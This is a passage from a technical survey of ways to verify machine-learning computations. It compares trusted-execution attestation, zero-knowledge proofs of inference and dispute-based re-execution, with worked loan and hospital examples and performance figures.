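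Those low figures are for long answers. On eight GPUs, with an input of 1,024 tokens, the loss was 1.1 per cent for answers of 2,048 tokens and 14.4 per cent for answers of 256. Most of the loss comes from encrypted traffic between GPUs while they process the input, and a long answer spreads it over more tokens. Unless M fits on a single GPU, PrivaLoan's loss would be close to the high end, because its input is many documents and its output is one word.

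Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange results at every step. Asad and Grunseid measured a step of a 41-billion-parameter model at 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, an increase of 13 per cent. With a faster, less precise number format, the increase was 24 per cent. They attribute the slowdown to a hardware limit that software can't remove.

These benchmarks ran on only one machine with eight GPUs, so they didn't measure training across a whole data centre. Such training would probably slow down more, because confidential mode also blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs in different machines.

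Services that keep switching models also lose a lot of throughput, because each model passes through the encrypted connection when it loads. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found throughput 45 to 70 per cent higher without confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31 to 41 per cent.

Companies with an interest in confidential computing produced the lowest figures. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and several of Zhu's co-authors work for Phala. But Phala also employs Yin and Wang, who published some of the higher figures. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity at first, which is sensible for a lender that hasn't tuned its software. Even a loss of 40 per cent leaves a large model usable, which the cryptographic methods can't yet do.

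### Attesting to data, training and answers

An ordinary attestation shows which program started. Chantasantitam and colleagues built PAL\*M to also show what the program did. The program hashes its inputs and outputs and puts the hashes in the quote's free field, along with the operation's name and the challenge. If the operation used a GPU, the quote also includes the GPU's report.

For training, the hashes cover the data, the settings, the model's architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the finished weights. Other quotes cover data preparation, fine-tuning, benchmark scores, a single answer or a whole chat. The checker sees only the hashes of private items.

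A checker can join quotes whose hashes match. MediModels could publish one quote that links a dataset to a set of weights and another that links the same weights to a test score. When a hospital later receives a diagnosis, a third quote links the diagnosis to those weights. The hospital can then trace the diagnosis back to the dataset without seeing any patient records.

The chain fails if the dataset's hash doesn't describe the data that the model learned from. Training sets are often too large for the protected memory (The Pile, a well-known text collection, is over 800 gigabytes), so the data stays on an ordinary disk and the program fetches records in random order as it needs them. If the program hashes the whole file first, the cloud company can swap some records afterwards. The quote then contains the clean dataset's hash even though the model learned from altered data.

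According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, an earlier system called Atlas has this weakness. Atlas has TEEs attest to each step in a model's life and publishes the attestations in a public log, but it hashes whole files and leaves the GPU's work unprotected.

Hashing each record as the program reads it would close the gap, but an ordinary running hash depends on the order of the records, and training shuffles them. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which doesn't depend on order. For records d₁ to dₙ it computes

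H = h(d₁‖1) · h(d₂‖2) · … · h(dₙ‖n) mod q,

where h turns its input into a large number, ‖ joins the record to its position in the dataset, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so a full pass through the data always gives the same H. The positions stop the cloud company from answering a request for record 7 with record 12 and making up for it later, which would otherwise leave the product unchanged.

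This adds about 2.4 milliseconds per record. Training GPT-2, a small language model, took 425 minutes instead of 401, and fine-tuning three larger models took at most about 2 per cent longer. But collecting statistics on the same text took 577 minutes instead of 332, because it needs so little work per record. If the checker knows only the ordinary hash of the file, somebody also has to prove once that both hashes describe the same data.

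These times add to the slowdown from TDX itself. A single question to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5, mostly because the program first hashed 15 gigabytes of weights. The wait almost tripled, though Chantasantitam and colleagues report a 66 per cent overhead because they divide the extra time by the total. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227, because the program hashed the weights only once. A service could therefore hash its weights once at the start and add little time per question, as long as nobody could change the weights afterwards.

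Their threat model assumes the attacker controls the host machine, its disk and the network. They trust Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware and exclude physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks of information through things like timing. Under those assumptions, they verified the protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on protocols.

### Attesting to a single operation

PAL\*M also depends on the software inside the virtual machine behaving as intended. The same group's second system, EVOLVE, deals with bugs that let an attacker take over after startup. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that such bugs are common in widely used machine-learning libraries. Suppose PrivaLoan keeps a careful model and one that is cheaper to run in the same virtual machine. An attacker who exploits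 a bug could make the cheaper model write the decision, and an ordinary quote would look the same.

EVOLVE rewrites the program before anyone installs it, so that most writes to memory, and every call whose destination the program computes while running, go through a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. The monitor lets only the requested model write to the area that holds the output. It keeps four flags, which record whether the operation began, whether it finished, whether all its writes were allowed and whether all its calls were allowed. The quote contains the input, the output and the flags, and the checker accepts it only if all four flags equal 1.

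The attacker in this threat model is stronger than the one in PAL\*M because it can exploit bugs inside the virtual machine as well as control the host. The hardware must still be sound, and physical attacks and side channels are again out of scope. Chantasantitam and colleagues formally verified the functions that make the monitor's decisions, but not the rest of the monitor.

Each checked write takes about half a microsecond. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times for small neural networks, with a worst case of 3.73. The largest delay was under 2 milliseconds.

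All these models were tiny, at most 29 megabytes, and ran without a GPU. EVOLVE can't monitor what a GPU writes to its own memory, and NVIDIA's drivers need an operating-system kernel, which EVOLVE doesn't yet support. EVOLVE therefore can't check a large language model. It could suit PrivaLoan if M is a set of decision trees, which a loan-scoring model may well be.

### Training on records from several hospitals

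Several hospitals could help MediModels through federated learning, in which only model updates leave each hospital. Chen and colleagues describe two weaknesses. A dishonest server can sometimes reconstruct records from the updates or work out whether a particular patient was in the data, and MediModels has to give its model to every hospital. MediModels also can't tell from an update whether a hospital computed it from genuine records.

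Chen and colleagues' own system, Citadel++, moves the work into TEEs. The hospitals encrypt their datasets, MediModels encrypts its model and training code, and they all upload the encrypted files to ordinary cloud storage. A key service running in a TEE holds the keys, and each owner checks its attestation before handing over a key. The service releases the keys to the training machines only if their attestations show that they are running the expected software with the agreed settings. One TEE per hospital computes updates from that hospital's data, and another TEE combines the updates.

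Because the training code is secret, the hospitals can't read it to check that it won't copy patient records to a disk or hide them in the weights. Citadel++ therefore runs the code without network access and with its own isolated files. Updates can leave only through a barrier that limits their size and adds noise to give differential privacy. These restrictions made training one language-type model take 3.6 per cent longer. Chen and colleagues report speeds similar to those of ordinary federated learning, and up to 113 times those of earlier privacy-preserving systems on GPUs.

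Federated learning still has one clear advantage in that the records never leave the hospital. In a pooled system, every raw record is at risk if someone breaks the TEEs, an attack that Chen and colleagues leave out of scope. For a few hospitals with their own computers and a small model, federated learning with added noise is probably the safer choice.

TEEs look better when the model is large or secret, or when a buyer will want evidence of how MediModels trained it. They are also the only realistic option for Alice, who contributes from her phone and can't train a large model on it.

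### Confidential inference in use

Several companies run models so that only a program in a TEE can read the customer's prompt. Microsoft's Azure has this in preview, and NEAR AI Cloud, Tinfoil, Venice and RedPill (the middleman in Grigor and colleagues' tests) already sell it. Anthropic has published a design written with the security company Pattern Labs in 2025. Apple described its system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. An iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it, and outside researchers can inspect that software.

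In its basic form, confidential inference gives proof only to the customer. The customer's device checks the attestation, opens an encrypted session with the program and receives the answer. But the device holds the session's keys, as Bob's phone does when he visits his bank, so it could forge a recording of the session. Apple's log shows anyone what software the servers may run, but not what a server replied to a particular request.

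To convince a third party, an answer has to be signed with a key that the customer doesn't hold. PAL\*M does this by putting hashes of the question, the model and the answer in a quote, which takes about a second to produce. A faster way is for the program to create a signing key inside the TEE, have the hardware attest to it once, and then sign every answer with it. A customer who may need to show an answer to a court or a regulator should ask for one of these signatures, because the session check convinces only the person who made it.

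## The case for zero-knowledge proofs

A signature made inside a TEE will convince a court only if the court trusts the company that made the chip. Supporters of zero-knowledge proofs want to remove the need for that trust, so that anyone could check a claim using only the proof and a published commitment to the model, while relying on a few well-studied mathematical assumptions.

This matters most when hardware security fails, because anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can attest to any loan decision they like. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) cites published attacks on Intel's SGX, such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. A zero-knowledge proof needs no such key. An attacker with full control of Bob's phone could read his data or stop the phone from producing a proof, but couldn't make it prove a false decision.

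*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds that anyone can check a proof at any later time without the weights. Bob could show the proof of M's decision to PrivaLoan today and to an ombudsman next year. The prover can also use any hardware, whereas attestation works only on chips that support it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that confidential GPUs do not help when a model runs on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

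Some proof systems do rely on a secret, but only once, when their public parameters are created. DeepProve and the EZKL toolkit use parameters from a ceremony in which many people each contribute a random number and then destroy it. Anyone who had all the numbers could forge proofs, so at least one participant has to be honest. Systems that rely only on hashes, such as FlashProve and Sable, need no ceremony.

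### What the proof establishes

The prover claims to know weights θ and an input X that match the public commitments, Com(θ) and c = Com(X), and give the public output Y = f_θ(X).

A proof system for this claim needs three properties, including completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the checker accepts if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol. Soundness limits the chance that the checker accepts a false claim. Solberg calculates this chance as 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, for his system, Sable.

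Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if a program called the simulator, given only the public values, can produce transcripts that the checker couldn't tell from real ones. She could then have generated the transcript herself, so she can't have learned anything about X from it. The simulator can do this because it picks the checker's random questions in advance, which a real prover can't do.

The proof must also show that the prover has the weights, not only that suitable weights exist. A commitment is much shorter than the weights, so a vast number of possible files match it, and some of them would probably give any Y that Bob wanted. Nobody can find those files, so proving that the prover has the weights gives a much stronger guarantee, which cryptographers call knowledge soundness.

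### Turning a network into arithmetic

These proofs work in a finite field, which usually means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. After every addition or multiplication, you divide by p and keep only the remainder. If p is 101, for example, 60 + 50 = 9. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points of the field, so comparing their values at one random point nearly always shows whether they are the same. Most of the checks below depend on this.

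Neural networks usually use floating-point numbers, which don't fit this scheme because their rounding depends on the order of the operations. The developer therefore builds an integer version of the model, for example by multiplying every weight by 256 and rounding. A negative number such as −3 becomes p − 3. The proof covers this integer version, which may differ from the model the company serves. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, gives the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions.

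A dishonest prover can also exploit the finite field to cheat. If p is 101, then 50 and 151 are the same number in the field, so a prover could swap them without breaking any equation. zkLLM and zkGPT avoid this by using primes of about 256 bits, which are larger than any value in the model, but each multiplication then takes many machine instructions. Sable uses a 31-bit prime, about 2.1 billion, which suits ordinary processors. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can already reach about 540 million, so Solberg has to add a bound to every step to show that nothing wraps around.

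### Checking a matrix product

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, which is much easier to check than to do. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]],

and suppose the prover claims that AB = C. The checker picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it:

- Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), so A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143).
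- Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143).

The two results match, and she never had to multiply A by B. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (63, 145) and she would have rejected C.

The verifier must not reveal r until the prover has committed to C. A prover who knew that r = (1, 2) could change the bottom row of C to (45, 49), which gives 45 + 98 = 143 and passes. If r is random, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Suppose one row of C is wrong by (d₁, d₂), where d₂ is not zero. The error goes unnoticed only if d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ = 0, and for each r₁, exactly one of the p possible values of r₂ makes that true.

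This method, known as Freivalds' algorithm, saves more computation as matrices grow. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, but the check takes 3n². For n = 4,096, the check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

### From the matrix check to sumcheck

Freivalds' algorithm isn't enough for the loan, because the checker has to read all of A, B and C, which contain Bob's data or values computed from it. With the sumcheck protocol, she needs only a single value derived from each matrix.

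The first step is to turn each matrix into a polynomial that passes through its entries. If we number the rows and columns 0 and 1, the three matrices become

A(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k, B(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j, C(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij.

For example, C(1, 1) is the bottom-right entry, 50. The prover now claims that C(i, j) = A(i, 0)·B(0, j) + A(i, 1)·B(1, j). Both sides are polynomials, so the checker can test the equation at a point outside the matrix.

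1. She picks i = 2 and j = 3 at random. The claimed value is C(2, 3) = 100.
2. The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = A(2, k)·B(k, 3) = 40 + 18k + 2k². She confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. She picks k = 4 at random and computes g(4) = 144.
4. The prover opens the commitments at one point each, showing that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16. Since 9 × 16 = 144, she accepts.

With the wrong entry, 51, C(2, 3) would be 106. The true g adds up to 100, so the prover would have to send a different polynomial. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so he would pass the check at a random k with probability at most 2/p. Real systems make this negligible by drawing the random numbers from a larger field.

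This example needs only one round because each entry of C is a sum of two terms. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, each of which halves the number of terms left. An inner dimension of 4,096 therefore takes 12 rounds.

The check also needs the value C(2, 3), which in many systems comes from the layer above, whose check ended with a claim about its input. The proof works backwards through the network in this way until the only claims left are about X and the weights, which the verifier checks against the commitments.

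The checker doesn't have to be online, because the prover can get each random number by hashing everything sent so far. This prevents him from choosing the numbers and turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check.

Each opening reveals something about the committed values. Zero-knowledge systems mask the openings with random numbers. Sable leaves its openings unmasked, so it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a company's secret weights.

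### Tables for softmax and normalisation

Some steps in a language model aren't sums of products. Softmax turns a list of scores s₁, s₂, … into weights that add up to 1 by computing e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ). Normalisation divides a list of numbers by the square root of their average square. Exponentials and square roots take many operations to express in field arithmetic, so the developer makes a table of every permitted input and its correct output. The prover then shows that each pair it used is in the table.

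A common method for this is LogUp. It packs each pair into one number, and the checker sends a random α. If the prover used the values f₁ to f_N, and the table contains t₁ to t_T with tⱼ used mⱼ times, then

Σ 1/(α − fᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ).

The prover can use sumcheck to prove both sums. A value that isn't in the table breaks the equation for almost every α, unless it appears exactly p times, because p copies of any value add up to zero in the field. This is a practical concern for Sable because a 16,384-token proof involves about 700 billion lookups and p is only 2.1 billion. Solberg prevents the problem by splitting the lookups into groups of fewer than p.

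Tables grow quickly with input length, and a 24-bit input needs one with 16.8 million rows. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes splitting long inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits. This works well for exponentials because e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b, so two tables of 4,096 rows can replace the large one.

In a small network, the lookup table can take longer to prove than the matrix multiplications. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that proving one block takes 4.8 seconds at width 64 and 5.4 seconds at width 256. The times are close because the table takes up most of both.

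### Joining Bob's two proofs

Bob can now prove both parts of his claim to PrivaLoan, as long as both proofs are about the same X. Suppose PrivaLoan acts as the oracle in DECO's two-party mode.

1. Bob's phone and PrivaLoan fetch the bank's reply together. Bob picks a random number ρ and sends c = H(X‖ρ), where H is a hash function and X is the part of the reply that M needs.
2. He proves that the text behind c comes from the right place in the reply the bank sent.
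3. His phone runs M and proves that he knows an X and a ρ for which H(X‖ρ) = c and M(X) = Y.
4. PrivaLoan checks both proofs against the same c.

The shared c prevents Bob from using a better statement in step 3, and the random number ρ hides his balance from PrivaLoan. A bank balance has few plausible values, so without ρ, PrivaLoan could hash each one until the result matched c.

Combining the two proofs takes some engineering. The bank sends characters and M works on integers, so step 3 must also prove that "12,400" was correctly converted to 12400. The two proofs may also use different fields and kinds of commitment. The simplest solution is to recompute the hash inside the proof about M. Solberg built the parts needed for BLAKE3, a fast hash function, and measured 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block on a large GPU. At that rate, hashing a 100-kilobyte statement would add about 5 milliseconds.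 A phone would be much slower, but the hash shouldn't be the main obstacle.

The shared commitment shows that X came from the bank, but not that X is about Bob. If a richer friend lent Bob her login, both proofs would pass, so PrivaLoan should also require a proof that the name on the account matches the name on the application. PrivaLoan would then rely on the bank's records and on mathematics, without involving a chip maker or a separate oracle company.

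### What the systems can do

zkLLM, from 2024, was an early system for proving models with billions of parameters. zkGPT followed in 2025 and proved GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a server without a GPU, though Xia and colleagues infer that the input was only 32 tokens. The table compares zkLLM with three later systems.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
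| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | under 200 kB | 2.4 s (7-billion model) |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 1,278 s for 1,024 tokens | 18.1 MB | 5.1 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 110 tokens a second | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 to 21 s |
| Sable (not zero-knowledge) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s |

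The machines and security levels differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of speed. The checking time for zkLLM comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which reports a proving time of 388 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues timed one layer of a model that size, using a different version of the code, and estimated that the whole model would take 25.5 minutes.

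DeepProve's published speeds also need careful reading, because the timer starts only after DeepProve has run the model and recorded the intermediate values. Its developers report up to 86 tokens a minute for Gemma 3. When Xia and colleagues repeated a setting for which the developers report 64, they got 57, but the whole job took 1,615 seconds for 512 tokens, or 19 tokens a minute.

FlashProve, which Anthropic published in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, proves Maverick's output at a rate of about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. An earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Proving is faster because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. FlashProve also gets its speed by proving 24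 requests together, so a customer would wait nearly four minutes for a batch of full-length requests.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a proving time per GPU about 72 times that of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Song gives a range of 71 to 93 and says the comparison is with prefill, when a model reads its input all at once. Prefill uses a GPU much more efficiently than writing an answer token by token, so proving should take a smaller multiple of the GPU time needed for a full answer.

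Even so, TEEs add far less overhead. The worst slowdown in the benchmarks above was about 40 per cent, whereas FlashProve needs some 70 times the computation. But when each answer is valuable, the price of a proof matters more than this ratio. Solberg puts the GPU cost of a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, which is too expensive for a free chatbot but negligible for a mortgage decision.

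FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and only mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, after which the company must prepare another. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that by default a proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. Another setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

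None of the large-model systems would run on Bob's phone. FlashProve, for example, needs an 80-gigabyte GPU and nearly 300 gigabytes of ordinary memory. So if M were a large language model, Bob would have to reveal X to whoever produced the proof. The loan case therefore works without trusted hardware only if M is small. Lenders can often use small models. However, Uddin and colleagues found that EZKL couldn't handle gradient-boosted trees, a popular type for credit scoring, without custom work.

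A bug could also undo the guarantee. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues worked on, the code didn't tie the weights' values to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone altered the weights. The fault was in the code rather than the mathematics, but a checker runs the code. FlashProve's developers wrote machine-checked proofs of their protocol and a slow reference verifier in Lean, a language for such proofs. Their fast verifier agreed with the reference verifier on every test, but the developers still warn that the paper, the Lean version and the running code might not match exactly.

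### Where the time goes

Proving is slow partly because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the network. The record of these values, called the witness, can be much larger than the model. The prover also has to work in field arithmetic, while GPUs get most of their speed from low-precision multiplication.

Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found no single bottleneck. In zkLLM with 1,024 tokens, opening the commitments took the most time, at 36 per cent of the total. With 2,048 tokens, building the witness took the most, at 44 per cent. In a related system for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds whatever the length of the input, but opening the intermediate values rose from 6 seconds at 64 tokens to 55 at 2,048. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that going from 4 to 32 tokens made GPT-2 proofs take about 1.8 times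 as long, a much larger effect than changing the precision of the weights.

Memory often limits proving before speed does. DeepProve used 60 gigabytes of RAM for 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens, with a model of only 270 million parameters.

Special hardware helps less than its headline figures suggest, because speeding up one part of a prover leaves the other parts as slow as before. One reprogrammable chip sped up the commitment step by as much as 264 times but a complete prover by only 3.85 times. One GPU design ran sumcheck eight times as fast but gained only between 27 and 64 per cent overall. Even if building the witness took no time, zkLLM with 2,048 tokens would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Nine of the twenty hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed mainly speed up two operations that matter less for large language models than sumcheck and lookups do, and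 only three had tests on neural networks.

Changing the model's number format is probably a better approach. If a company served its model in integers that never exceeded p, an ordinary run on its existing chips would produce most of the witness. Researchers have also used the matrix units in GPUs for field arithmetic and report a 36-fold gain over ordinary GPU code. Software tuning alone has been less promising so far. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM, and the proving time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

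### Who could use these proofs now

Auditors of AI companies are the most obvious customers for zero-knowledge proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that a company is serving the model that outsiders tested. Auditors can also wait a few minutes for a proof, which most chatbot users won't do.

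Nobody seems ready to sell zero-knowledge proofs for frontier models. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to govern AI models in use, based on evidence from four vendors. Fifteen could already rely on commercial technology if the operator cooperated, but none was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. Zero-knowledge proofs should be most useful when the operator is uncooperative.

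Bank supervision is a more modest use that needs only small models. Uddin and colleagues designed a system for SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on the risks of banks' models. Examiners currently review documents and sometimes model weights and customer data. Under this system, a bank would commit to its model and records and prove statistics about them.

They tested it on 32,768 mortgage applications from 2022. The first statistic was the demographic-parity gap, the difference between the rates at which a model approves two groups of applicants. A single proof for all the rows failed because the running total overflowed after a few thousand rows, so they split the data into 32 batches. Each proof took under four seconds, and the combined result was within 0.0029 of the true gap. A second statistic, which measures how well the model's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, took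 about 15 seconds per batch.

These are two of the nine controls in the design, and some of the safeguards are specified but not implemented. An examiner is supposed to supply a fresh random number to determine which rows the bank uses, so that the bank can't pick flattering ones. The test used a fixed, published number, and the proofs didn't show that the bank had drawn the sample correctly. Uddin and colleagues concede that a TEE would be faster and simpler to deploy, and they leave the choice to the supervisor. Neither method can establish whether the bank's loan records are true. An oracle wouldn't help either, because the records come from the bank under examination.

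## The case for repeating the computation

Supporters of the third approach would check a model by having someone else run it again. Ordinary GPUs are enough, the company that serves the model works at close to its normal speed, and nobody has to trust a chip maker. If two runs disagree, a referee can find out which is wrong by redoing a tiny part of the work.

Setting Bob's privacy aside for now, suppose PrivaLoan pays a cloud company to run M. The company could save money by running a smaller model while charging for M. PrivaLoan wants to catch this without buying enough GPUs to run M itself.

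### Several machines, one answer

Juels and Koushanfar propose drawing the committee from a decentralised oracle network, a group of independently run machines that supply blockchains with outside data. The members could run different models on X and combine their answers, instead of all running S. That might give a better decision, but it would no longer show that Y came from S.

A committee is simple, but a committee of three does three times the work on every request. It also needs an honest majority. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, compare this with a system that needs only one honest checker. If each of ten checkers has an even chance of being dishonest, the probability that at least one is honest is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent, while the probability of an honest majority is only about 38 per cent. Both figures assume that the checkers go wrong independently, which might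 not be true of ten machines in the same data centre.

A single honest checker loses a vote to nine dishonest ones, so it can win only if a referee has some way to tell that it is right.

### Finding the disputed step

In opML, a provider posts a result along with a deposit, called a stake. The result becomes final after a challenge period unless a checker, who also puts up a stake, runs the model and disputes it. In a dispute, the provider and checker search for the point where their runs diverged, and the loser forfeits their stake.

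Suppose the run has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps. Both parties start from the same model and input but end with different results. When the referee asks, each sends a hash of the computer's memory as it stood after a particular step.

1. They compare hashes after step 524,288, which is halfway. If the hashes match, the runs parted in the second half. If not, they parted in the first.
2. They compare hashes in the middle of the half that remains, and keep halving.
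3. After 20 rounds, one step is left. The parties agree on the memory before it but not after it.
4. The referee carries out that step and sees who was wrong.

If the provider cheated at step 700,000, for example, the hashes match at step 524,288, differ at 786,432, match at 655,360 and differ at 720,896. Searching a run about a thousand times longer takes only ten more rounds.

The referee doesn't need the whole memory to redo one step. Each hash is the root of a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing pieces of data in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until one value is left. A party can prove what one piece contains by supplying that piece and a few hashes.

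Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism already settle disputes about simple programs in this way, with each step being one processor instruction. The method works badly for neural networks because both parties have to run the program on a simulated processor whose instructions the referee can check. According to *Agatha*, which describes an earlier dispute system for neural networks, this is orders of magnitude slower than running the network normally. The simulated processor in opML can also address only 4 gigabytes of memory, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model needs about 26.

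Conway and colleagues therefore search in two phases. They first treat each operation in the network, such as a matrix multiplication, as one step, so both parties can use their GPUs. They then translate only the disputed operation into processor instructions and search those. This lets a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory handle the Llama model.

Mirkin, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed another dispute system, Arbigraph, which handles programs of any form and lets each party do many calculations at once. In their tests, the gain from doing so grew in proportion to matrix size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* mainly concerns less demanding spot checks on a model's internal values, but it also includes a search between two competing servers.

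### Why two honest runs can differ

A search that compares hashes works only if honest runs agree to the last digit. Fixing the random seed removes one source of difference, but floating-point addition also depends on the order of the numbers. In double precision,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1.

Near 10¹⁶, the numbers that this format can store are 2 apart. The computer therefore rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶, and the 1 is lost before the subtraction.

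A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and adds up their partial sums. The order of addition depends on the chip and the software, and sometimes on which thread finishes first, so even the same GPU can give two different results. The differences are usually tiny, but any difference changes the hash completely, and the search could then make an honest provider appear to have cheated.

Rounding errors can also change the answer. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error can affect which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

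Conway and colleagues avoid the problem by using fixed-point numbers, which are in effect integers, and software that does floating-point arithmetic identically on every machine. Fixed-point numbers reduce accuracy slightly. They are probably the best choice for a small loan model, but companies that serve large models want to keep their fast floating-point software.

### Verde: always add in the same order

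*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses a library called RepOps to make honest runs produce identical results. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU compute many entries at once, but has it add the terms within each entry one after another, always in the same order. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials.

The fixed order leaves part of the GPU idle. The table shows how much longer each job took with RepOps than with ordinary GPU software.

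| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

Large matrix multiplications alone took about 35 per cent longer on the T4 GPU and 60 to 70 per cent longer on the RTX 3090. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of less than 30 per cent.

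All these tests used 32-bit numbers on a single GPU. Arun and colleagues say their method also works at lower precision, but RepOps doesn't support lower-precision numbers yet because fewer GPUs follow the arithmetic standard for 16-bit numbers. A company that serves M in 16 bits would therefore lose more speed than the table suggests. If M needed several GPUs, the company couldn't use RepOps.

Verde itself is the procedure for settling disputes. PrivaLoan gives the job to two or more providers and acts as the referee. If their answers differ, each sends a list of hashes, one for each operation in the network, and PrivaLoan finds the first pair that doesn't match. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, PrivaLoan can settle that from the agreed model and the earlier hashes. It has to run the operation itself only if they claim different outputs from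 the same inputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

Verde also covers training, where the providers first have to find the training step on which they disagree. They save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intervals, and rerun only the disputed stretch. With 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they repeat less than 6 per cent of the training. Arun and colleagues estimate that the checkpoints for an 8-billion-parameter model take up a few hundred gigabytes, but they count only the weights. To resume training, a provider also needs the optimiser's state, which is twice the size of the weights, so the storage needed is about three times their estimate.

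PrivaLoan gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest and give different answers, Verde exposes all but one and accepts the last one's false result. If they collude on the same false result, there is no dispute, so Verde exposes none of them.

Two providers running the 8-billion-parameter model with RepOps would use about four times the GPU time of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimated that a cryptographic proof took at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself. FlashProve has since reduced that to roughly 70 times, so repetition still takes less computing, but the difference is much smaller.

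### TAO: allow small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) lets each provider use its normal GPU software and accepts results that differ slightly. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights, the structure of the network and a tolerance for each operation. In a dispute, the challenger looks for the first part of the network where its output and the provider's differ by more than the tolerance.

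TAO has two kinds of tolerance. One comes from the rules of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, each addition has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, so the error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) · u · Σ|xᵢ|.

For 4,097 numbers whose absolute values add up to 1, this limit is 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024. The errors partly cancel in practice. If they are independent and average zero, a limit of about 4u√(n − 1), here 0.000015, holds with a probability of at least 99.93 per cent.

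The other kind of tolerance is measured. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU, recorded how much the results of each operation varied, and set the tolerances at three times the largest differences. For language models, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones.

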